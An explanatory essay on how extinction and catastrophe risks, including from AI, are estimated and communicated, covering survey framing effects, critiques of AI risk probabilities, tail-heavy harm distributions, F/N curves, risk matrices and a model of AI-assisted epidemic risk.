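Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. On these figures, college graduates look far more worried than superforecasters.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute asked participants to fill in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. It also showed them ten examples of other probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

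Two things changed at once, so the survey can't show which of them caused the fall.

| | No examples | Ten examples, some of them very rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | Not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Asking for a percentage may push people towards numbers between 1 and 99, because most everyday percentages fall in that range. Seeing a lightning strike given as 1 in 300,000 may push them towards very long odds. To separate the two effects, researchers would also have to ask for a percentage with the lightning example and for odds without it, preferably using a different random group for each of the four combinations. Answering the question a second time may also have affected people's answers, and using separate random groups would rule that out.

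The survey shows that the public's 5% was not a stable belief, but the lower figure is no more credible as a considered estimate. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, the chance of one by 2100 is about 1 in 1.3 million. That is more than ten times the respondents' median of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes. Even if some people would survive the impact, that median allows for very little risk from war, disease or AI. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and took one from whatever the question supplied.

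It is unknown whether experts would do the same. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, since the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the public's answers fell so far that a much smaller effect would still be large. If the experts' 3% fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 33,000. The tournament's background material on AI may also have anchored participants' answers, since it listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

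Morris describes plans to test other ways of asking, such as having people say whether a risk is larger or smaller than the risk of a lightning strike. When the institute published its scoring of the tournament in 2025, it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. No one has yet run the separated experiment on experts, so the choice between percentages and odds is an unmeasured source of error in every survey of this kind.

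### The argument against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard such estimates. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results. Their argument rests on the principle that a legitimate government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, it has to justify the ban to the people who lose by it, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't enough unless the forecaster can explain it.

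Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. An estimate based on past frequencies needs a reference class, a set of similar events to count. An insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city, and its estimate might change by 20% if it used a different set. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

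A reliable theory could make up for the lack of observed frequencies. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones, know how impacts become rarer as size increases, and can estimate how much energy would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and government decisions, for which no comparable theory exists.

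That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the wide range of answers in the tournament and to the participants' written explanations, which relied on the kind of speculation anyone might offer. A forecaster's good record may not make up for a missing explanation, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and ordinary records contain little information about rare events.

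To illustrate the last point, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, and so overstates one-in-a-million risks by 10,000 times. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would do better on the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts. On the Brier score, another standard method, it would take around a trillion.

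Those numbers are so large because the two people forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and a similar calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand questions for either score. A test made up entirely of such rare events would need about a thousand questions. Researchers could run one in simulated worlds where they know the true probabilities. Morris proposes exercises of that kind, as do Karger and colleagues. Skill with rare events can therefore be measured in principle, though a good result in a simulation might not carry over to AI either.

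Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI, so their argument is one-sided as an assessment of accuracy. Since they wrote, the tournament's scoring has shown that the best-known forecasters badly underestimated AI progress, which is at least one reason the estimates could be too low.

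Finally, they consider what happens when a government takes the number seriously. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% chance of catastrophe could justify stopping AI development, while a 0.01% chance might justify much less. If nobody can tell which figure is right, they argue, the calculation makes a drastic policy look more rigorous than it is. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and help even if the risk is negligible.

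The most important reply is that officials can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction r of the chance of a disaster that does L of damage. If p is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, the precaution is worth its cost when

p > C / (r × L)

If a policy costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster, it breaks even when the probability of the disaster is 0.2%. An official who rejects the policy as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower than that. Karger likewise argues in his interview that debates about AI policy already assume that the risks are large enough to matter, or that they aren't, and that published forecasts let people see where they disagree. He compares these forecasts with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

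This shows that refusing to give a number isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that any published number is accurate. An official can also reject a precaution for reasons unrelated to its expected value, such as a right to publish software. Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the problem by favoring policies that are meant to be worthwhile at any probability. A commenter on their essay asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The same commenter pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event.

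Their principle about justification can also be used against them, because companies that build dangerous technology impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and the companies' confidence that all will be well is a controversial belief too. Morris notes that some supporters of the precautionary principle go further. They see unreliable numbers as a reason for more caution, so they would treat a risk of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001% if forecasters can't distinguish the two.

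A government may also need less precision than the critics assume. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the risk of extinction from AI, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among work on various existential risks. An unreliable probability can be good enough to rank priorities or justify cheap precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger for an expensive measure whose value depends on whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%.

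### Allowing for error and averaging over doubt

An estimate may rest on an argument that is itself wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for this. They were interested in calculations that put tiny probabilities on disasters, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Such a calculation gives the probability of the disaster only on the assumption that its theory, its model and its arithmetic are sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

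P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million, so it accounts for almost all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the published estimate. A second, independent argument for safety would help much more than making the original calculation more precise, which would hardly change the total.

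The correction matters less for larger estimates, and it can lower them. If a model gives a 5% risk of an AI takeover but has an even chance of being badly wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total is 3%. Someone still has to judge how likely a flaw is and how much danger would remain if there were one, because the formula doesn't provide those inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise observe that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. The correction is most useful as a check on very small estimates, such as a claimed AI risk of one in a million or less.

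The formula combines the probabilities someone considers possible into one by taking a weighted average. This sometimes throws away information, as people often object. Suppose someone thinks the risk of a catastrophe is 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, with each equally likely. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 3.4%. For a single decision about one event, with no chance to learn more first, the mean is the right number, because someone who sold bets on the catastrophe at 0.1% would lose money on average. The logarithmic score rewards people for reporting the mean for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a pressure to exaggerate, since the median may be closer to what people mean by their "true belief". But anyone who really holds those three beliefs is committed to a 3.4% risk. The weak point is the belief itself, especially the one-in-three weight on 10%, which accounts for nearly all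 of the mean.

The mean is not enough when the same doubt affects several events, as with the earlier example of yearly risks that all depend on one unknown fact. The steps in a model can have the same problem. Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, with a mean of 50%. If the two probabilities are unrelated, the mean chance that both steps happen is 25%. If one unknown fact makes both probabilities high or both low, the mean chance is 41%, so multiplying the two means would understate the risk.

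Reporting only the mean probability also hides the value of finding out more. Suppose a government could spend $5 billion on a precaution that would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster, and the disaster's probability is equally likely to be zero or 8%. The mean of 4% gives an expected loss of $4 billion, so the precaution isn't worth buying. If a test revealed the true probability, the government would buy the precaution only when the probability was 8%, at an average cost of $2.5 billion. The test is therefore worth up to $1.5 billion, but a reader given only the 4% figure would see no reason to run it.

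Combining different people's forecasts is also a problem, because the result depends on the kind of average used. If three forecasters say 10%, 1% and 0.001%, the median is 1%, the mean is 3.7% and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) is 0.2%. The mean treats each forecaster as equally likely to be right, so the highest figure dominates. With the geometric mean, a single answer of zero makes the result zero whatever the others say, and some superforecasters in the tournament did answer zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, leaves the zeros out of its averages. On the questions the institute has scored, the median was considerably more accurate than individual forecasters, which supports using it for near-term events but doesn't show which average is best for extinction.

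### Numbers and words

American intelligence agencies have long experience with the drawbacks of using words instead of numbers, even when the numbers are very uncertain. In 1961 Brigadier General David Gray helped to review the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The review gave the plan a "fair chance" of success, by which Gray meant about 30%. Readers took the phrase as encouragement, and the landing failed. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Gray believed that his imprecise language contributed to the blunder, and a number might have prevented it.

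Ten years earlier, an American intelligence report had described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Experiments have found similar problems among ordinary readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed scale on which "very likely", for example, means at least 90%. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Even with the definitions available, readers chose figures closer to 50% than the panel intended, and they differed widely from one another. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase helped, and a later study in 24 countries found the same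 benefit. Adam Harris and Adam Corner showed in 2011 that people also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. This is a particular problem for statements of risk, which are supposed to give severity separately from probability.

Words are also too coarse for the smallest probabilities. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI and the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million would both fall into it, although the first is more than 100,000 times the second.

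In its 2026 system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and dangers, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) first as "very low" and later as "low". Readers can tell that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or increased a hundredfold, or whether either rating would satisfy a limit stated as a percentage. The company also has an incentive to choose the milder word when it rates its own product. A percentage would make the claim easier to challenge, but if Anthropic has no sound way to calculate one, the claim would be more precise without being better supported by evidence.

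People can also misinterpret a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Experts were baffled, since 15% is several times the median estimate in most surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor see a pattern in which experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer a plain statement of concern, such as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, even though they disagree with that statement.

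Their criticism applies mainly to numbers given without explanation. They want published forecasts to come with a clear account of the forecaster's reasoning and evidence, and they praise the tournament for providing one. They also cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why two identical probabilities can deserve different responses. A 1% risk based on thousands of observations and a 1% risk on which reasonable people differ by a factor of a hundred call for different decisions about, for example, whether to pay for more research before acting. A writer can show the difference by giving the probability, the range of serious opinion and the kind of evidence behind it. For extinction caused by AI, a writer using the 2022 tournament would report 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, add that the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and say that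 all these figures are based on judgement.

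## One threshold, an average, or the whole range of outcomes

Two people can agree on a 1% chance of a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths and still differ tenfold in how many deaths they expect. A threshold gives the chance that harm reaches a certain size, but not how much larger it would be. An average gives the expected number of deaths, but very different risks can have the same average. A full curve gives the chance of reaching each size of harm, so both the threshold probability and the average can be calculated from it, but it needs many more estimates.

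| Form | Example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing one size | 1% chance of at least 1,000 deaths | How many die beyond 1,000, and every smaller disaster |
| Expected harm | 100 deaths a year | Whether people die steadily or all at once |
| Full curve | Chance of at least 10, 100, 1,000 deaths and so on | How much confidence the curve deserves |

### How far past the threshold

If the disaster always killed exactly 1,000 people, the expected harm would be 1% of 1,000, or 10 deaths. Real disasters vary in size, and for many kinds, including epidemics and wars, a Pareto distribution describes the large ones fairly well. In this distribution, disasters ten times as large are rarer by the same factor at every scale. If p is the chance of reaching the threshold K, the chance of at least x deaths, for any x above K, is

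P(X ≥ x) = p × (K/x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly disasters become rarer as their death tolls rise. A disaster with ten times as many deaths is 100 times less likely if α is 2, but only about 13 times less likely if α is 1.1.

Every disaster that passes the threshold causes K deaths plus some further deaths. To find the average number of further deaths, add up the chance of a 1,001st death, the chance of a 1,002nd death and so on. That sum is very nearly the area under the curve (K/x)^α from K to infinity, which is K/(α − 1) if α is above 1. So

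average deaths per disaster = K + K/(α − 1) = K × α/(α − 1)

Disasters that kill at least 1,000 people kill 2,000 on average if the exponent is 2, and 11,000 if it is 1.1. Multiplying this average by the 1% chance of such a disaster gives the expected number of deaths from disasters of that size or larger.

| Size of the disaster | Average deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Chance of at least 1 million deaths |
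|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | None |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 1 in 100 million |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 11,000 | 110 | 1 in 200,000 |

The last row has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large outcomes account for much of the average. Half of its 110 expected deaths come from disasters that kill more than a million people. If the 1% is a yearly chance, even a ten-thousand-year record would probably contain no such disaster, and an average calculated from it would probably be too low. Raising the exponent from 1.1 to 1.2 would reduce the 110 expected deaths to 60. The formula sets no maximum on deaths, but capping them at a world population of 8 billion only lowers the 110 to about 90. With an exponent of 1 or less, the uncapped average is infinite, so any usable answer depends on the cap.

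Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, uses the same formula to show why a good forecast of an event can be a poor guide to its consequences. A binary forecast concerns something that either happens or doesn't, so a bet on it pays a fixed sum. A real-world payoff, such as a financial loss or a death toll, can take a wide range of values. Taleb compares the true expected harm past a threshold with the threshold multiplied by the probability of exceeding it, which is 10 deaths in the example. For a bell curve the two nearly agree, with the true figure about 15% higher at the threshold that outcomes exceed 1% of the time and about 6% higher at the one they exceed once in 10,000 times. For a Pareto tail with exponent α, the ratio is α/(α − 1) at every threshold, so raising the threshold doesn't narrow the gap. If α is 1.1, disasters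 that kill at least a million people kill 11 million on average. Taleb concludes that there is no "typical" disaster under heavy tails.

One of his examples is the bank Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in property prices. The bank was right that a collapse was coming, but it lost $10 billion because its positions gained from a mild fall and lost from a severe one.

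The chance of passing a threshold can fall while the expected harm from outcomes beyond it grows. Suppose forecasters expect 1,000 deaths on average, then become less certain but keep the same average. If their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve that Taleb also uses to make this point), the chance of more than 1,000 deaths can fall from 31% to 7%. Outcomes above 1,000 would contribute about 690 deaths to the average before the change and 930 after it, but someone who saw only the two percentages would think the danger had shrunk.

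Threshold forecasts can also be scored, because whether an epidemic killed more than 100,000 people usually has a clear answer. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, accept that yes/no predictions are largely unaffected by extreme surprises and model errors, while real exposures are sensitive to both. A forecaster may have good grounds for the 1% but almost none for choosing between exponents of 1.1 and 2, in which case an average would mix a fairly reliable number with a guess.

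Asking about several thresholds recovers much of the information lost by asking about only one. Taleb points out that matching an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of bets, but a rough match takes only a few. If forecasters give the chance of at least 1,000 deaths, at least 10,000, and so on up to a billion, their seven answers show how likely the death toll is to fall in each tenfold band. Assuming that every disaster is the smallest in its band gives a lower limit on the expected harm, and assuming the largest gives an upper limit. The two limits differ by a factor of ten at most, compared with a factor of eight million if forecasters answer only the 1,000-death question.

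### Different risks with the same average

Each of these yearly risks has an expected harm of 100 deaths.

| Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Chance of at least one such disaster in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 80 million | 8 billion | About 1 in 800,000 |

The main argument for treating them alike is that every death counts equally. A government that faces many separate risks and always reduces expected deaths as much as its budget allows will usually save the most lives in the long run. The risks can also look identical to the people exposed to them. If everyone in the world is equally likely to be a victim, each person's yearly chance of dying is 1 in 80 million in all three cases.

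Giving large disasters extra weight, beyond their death tolls, can also increase expected deaths. Farmer's proposed limit for reactors required an accident ten times larger to be about 32 times rarer. Suppose a government applied that ratio to deaths and counted a disaster with 10,000 deaths as 32 times as bad as one with 1,000. It would consider a 1% chance of the larger disaster as bad as a 32% chance of the smaller one. It would therefore accept up to 320 expected deaths from small disasters to avoid 100 from large ones.

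Most people nevertheless object more to large accidents. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* compares a 1 in 1,000 risk to one person with a 1 in a million risk to a group of 1,000. Both would kill the same number of people in the long run, but the risk to the group is usually less acceptable to people because many deaths at once are more newsworthy and cause more concern. News coverage alone is a weak reason to accept more deaths in small accidents to prevent large ones. A better reason is that a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals, close businesses and destroy trust in institutions. These harms don't always grow in line with the number of deaths, which supports counting them directly.

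The objection to using the average is stronger for the third risk. The long-run argument assumes that losses will balance out over the years, but nobody would survive this disaster to benefit. Extinction may also be worse than the deaths alone.

A 10% estimate can also be too low by at most a factor of ten, while a 1 in 80 million estimate could be too low by a factor of thousands. By Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is, the expected harm would rise from 100 deaths to about 900. Expected harm can also be overstated, because anyone could make a speculative threat outweigh well-documented ones by assigning it a small probability that nobody can check and a large enough death toll.

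The average therefore works well for choices that governments make repeatedly about accidents society can recover from, as in road safety. It is a poor guide to extinction, because it then depends almost entirely on one very uncertain probability and on what else humanity would lose.

### How to read an F/N curve

An F/N curve shows all of these sizes at once. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Each step along either axis usually represents a tenfold change, so small accidents and rare disasters both fit on the page. The curve cannot rise from left to right, because every event that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least 100.

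A threshold forecast corresponds to one point on the curve, which shows the yearly frequency of events that kill at least a given number of people. For rare events, this frequency is almost the same as the probability of at least one such event in a year. The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths per year if the axes are linear. On logarithmic axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line with a slope of −α.

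The Reactor Safety Study put the yearly chance of an accident at a single plant at 1 in 3 million for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in 100 million for 1,000 or more. The frequency falls by a factor of about three between 10 and 100 deaths and by a factor of ten between 100 and 1,000, so the curve of frequency against deaths becomes steeper. If it had continued at its initial slope, accidents with at least 1,000 deaths would have been about three times as likely as the study estimated.

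Such curves are easiest to draw where accidents are common enough to count. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a report for Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses records from 1967 to 2001 to compare railway accidents with road and air accidents. It also separates out the main-line train accidents that an automatic protection system could have prevented. Comparing the curves with and without those accidents shows whether the system would mainly prevent small accidents or large ones, which a single total of lives saved would not show.

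People can draw a limit on the same graph. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* describes a common version with two lines. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, those below the lower line are broadly acceptable, and those in between must be reduced further as far as is reasonably practicable. The slope of a limit line reflects people's attitude to large accidents, while the slope of a risk's own curve shows how often they happen.

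| Deaths | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1 million years |

A line with a slope of −1 is neutral about accident size, so a risk that follows it has the same expected deaths from accidents that kill 10 to 100 people as from those that kill 100 to 1,000. A slope of −2 allows the larger accidents only a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. TÜV Rheinland notes that a steep line favours designs with less potential for accidents that kill many people.

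Even a neutral line can reject the smaller of two risks, because it limits each accident size separately instead of limiting the total expected harm. Suppose a plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills exactly 100 people and happens once in 500 years. It breaks the first limit, although its expected harm is only 0.2 deaths a year. A plant whose curve follows the line from 10 to 1,000 deaths would pass, with an expected harm of about 0.56 deaths a year.

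In a statement on forecasting and pandemics, Taleb (2020) wrote that risk management is about the properties of tails, "not averages or survival functions". A survival function is an exceedance curve, so his criticism covers F/N curves as well as averages. It applies best to curves drawn from a few observations and extended far beyond them. For AI catastrophes, there are no observations of the far end, and a smooth line would make guesses look like data. But the tail exponent, which Taleb uses to describe a tail's heaviness, is the steepness of that far end, so the curve is still useful for showing what someone is assuming.

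### Why a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations use a coloured table, called a risk matrix, instead of a curve. It divides likelihood into bands along one side and severity into bands along the other, and rates each cell, for example as low, medium or high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists reasons why risk matrices are popular, including their simple traffic-light colours and a reputation for working with little data. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that national and international standards had encouraged their use in fields from road construction to terrorism, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

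Cox proved that risk matrices can rank risks wrongly, if the correct ranking is by expected harm. The proof depends on the straight edges between cells. For example, two neighbouring cells might both cover likelihoods from 1% to 10%, where one is rated medium and covers 100 to 1,000 deaths, and the other is rated high and covers 1,000 to 10,000. A 9% chance of 900 deaths belongs in the medium cell and has an expected harm of 81 deaths. A 1.1% chance of 1,100 deaths belongs in the high cell, although its expected harm is only about 12 deaths.

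The same method works for any two cells that share an edge and have different ratings. If the edge separates two severity bands, a risk on one side can be almost as severe as a risk on the other. If the risk in the lower-rated cell is also more likely, it can have the greater expected harm despite its lower rating. If the edge separates two likelihood bands, the same argument works with likelihood and severity exchanged. Every matrix with more than one rating has such a pair of cells, so moving the boundaries can't remove the problem.

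Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the proof, warns that risk matrices are more likely to produce errors when likelihood tends to fall as severity rises. A four-cell matrix can show the worst case. Suppose it divides likelihood at 50% and severity at 500 deaths, and rates a risk low if both are below those lines, high if both are above them, and medium otherwise.

| Chance | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
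|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100 | Medium | 65 |
| 45% | 300 | Low | 135 |
| 30% | 450 | Low | 135 |
| 10% | 650 | Medium | 65 |

Whenever this matrix gives two of the four risks different ratings, it gives the higher rating to the smaller risk, so it does worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* notes that in assessments of terrorism, the least likely events often have the largest impact. The same is probably true of AI, since forecasters usually give extinction a much lower probability than smaller disasters.

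Replacing the colours with scores introduces another error. Some organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A risk that scores 3 on both gets 9, and one that scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity gets 5. If each point represents a tenfold increase, the two risks have the same expected harm. Adding the scores would correctly give both risks a 6, because adding steps on a tenfold scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

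Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu defend matrices, saying that these can promote discussion and help distinguish high risks from low ones. The error in the first example is also limited. With tenfold bands, a risk can have at most ten times the expected harm of one in a higher-rated neighbouring cell, and many estimates of AI risk are uncertain by more than that. A matrix may therefore do little damage as a first sorting of rough opinions. But once someone has estimated a probability and a death toll, putting them in a matrix only discards information.

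### Righetti's estimates for AI-assisted epidemics

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines a threshold, an average, a range of outcomes and a matrix. Righetti estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. He also estimates the expected deaths, and places the results on a matrix adapted from the UK's National Risk Register.

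His model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of education and enough money, the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He gave each quantity a range, and a computer drew values from those ranges 100,000 times. Eleven reviewers (six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters) then made their own estimates. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

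| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic now | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.2% (0.01%–1%) |
| The same with AI help | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08%–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year now | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| The same with AI help | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

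In the rows with AI help, Righetti assumes that AI systems have passed two tests of their ability to assist an attacker and that nobody has added safeguards. The number of people able to make a virus in his model then rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members he thinks are less likely to attempt an attack.

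The central values in his table don't multiply to give his totals. He puts the deaths from an epidemic at 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths would be 3,750 expected deaths, not 2,000. With AI help, a 1.05% chance (the unrounded figure) would be about 26,000, not 14,000.

The likely reason is that the table combines two kinds of average. The 2.5 million is roughly a mean, but the 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated results. Righetti uses a lognormal distribution for deaths, and such a distribution with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. The mean is higher because of a small chance of very deadly epidemics. Using the median instead gives 1,500 and 10,500, which are closer to his totals. Rounding and the uneven shape of the simulated probabilities may account for the rest.

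The difference matters because expected harm is a mean. If the simulated yearly deaths are also roughly lognormal, Righetti's medians and ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year now and 58,000 with AI help. The increase would be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, and his estimate of $100 billion a year, which values those 12,000 deaths, would rise in proportion. But the higher figures depend heavily on the upper end of curves that he drew largely by judgement. A reader who distrusts that part of the curves has a reason to quote the medians, as long as it is clear that they are not means.

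Righetti's review of past epidemics shows how much an average can depend on the most extreme outcomes. Most of the sources he compared implied an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people cut the averages by more than half, to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. But forecasters in a related survey, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the historical data suggested, so including them at the historical rate could overstate the danger.

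His instructions to the reviewers included a simpler example. Suppose an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing a million and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. (The instructions print 100,000 for the middle case, but their total works only with a million.) The average is 1.4 million deaths, and about 70% of it comes from the worst case. If a reviewer described this risk with a lognormal range of 100,000 to 1 million, the average would be only 0.4 million. A range of 100,000 to 10 million would give 2.7 million, or 1.7 million if the distribution were cut off at 10 million. All three distributions might look reasonable to someone who hadn't calculated their averages.

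In a second scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers find deadlier viruses. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but his estimate of expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000. The six experts' estimates would rise from 0.6% to 0.8% and from 7,000 deaths to 68,000. Someone who followed only the chance of passing 10,000 deaths would see little difference between the two scenarios.

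The model's inputs may also affect one another. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only the share of them who would try, to one in a million. Raising both gave more than 100,000. If AI makes an attack easier, more people may also attempt one, and an estimate that treated the two changes as unrelated would then be too low.

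The reviewers broadly agreed with Righetti, but this is weaker support than it seems. They read a draft of his reasoning before answering, which may have anchored their estimates to his. Individual reviewers also disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and for some inputs their 90% ranges didn't overlap. Their uncertainty grew with each stage of the calculation. The typical range covered about a factor of ten for the number of potential attackers, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

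Medians from a small group can also be inconsistent with each other. With AI help, the six experts' median chance of an epidemic tripled, but their median for expected deaths rose by only 40%. Together, these figures imply that AI makes the average epidemic less than half as deadly, which is not part of the scenario. More likely, the medians for the two questions came from different experts.

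## Counting harm in lives

Righetti's estimates count the people an epidemic would kill but not those it would leave seriously ill. Most forecasts of large-scale harm from AI also count only deaths. Governments already record deaths, everyone knows what a death is, and a simple count weights rich and poor people's deaths equally. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators could start with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths. They also warn against neglecting discrimination or disinformation just because someone would first have to develop a way to measure them.

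Even deaths can be hard to count in a large disaster. Countries reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, but the World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in those years than it would have expected without the pandemic. A forecast of "at least 10 million deaths" would have been wrong by the first count and right by the second, so a careful forecaster has to specify which count to use.

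### Two epidemics in six units

In a hypothetical example, epidemic A mostly kills people in their seventies and eighties. Epidemic B kills fewer people, but most of them are young adults. Young adults also died in unusually large numbers in the 1918 influenza pandemic.

| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Years each victim would otherwise have lived | 10 | 50 |
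| Survivors with a serious long-term illness | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Length of the illness | 5 years | 40 years |
| Severity of the illness, from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The choice of unit determines which epidemic is worse.

| Unit | Epidemic A | Epidemic B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100,000 | 40,000 | A |
| Deaths plus serious illnesses or injuries | 300,000 | 50,000 | A |
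| Life-years lost | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | B |
| Disability-adjusted life-years | 1,200,000 | 2,160,000 | B |
| Micromorts, averaged over everyone alive | 12.5 | 5 | A |
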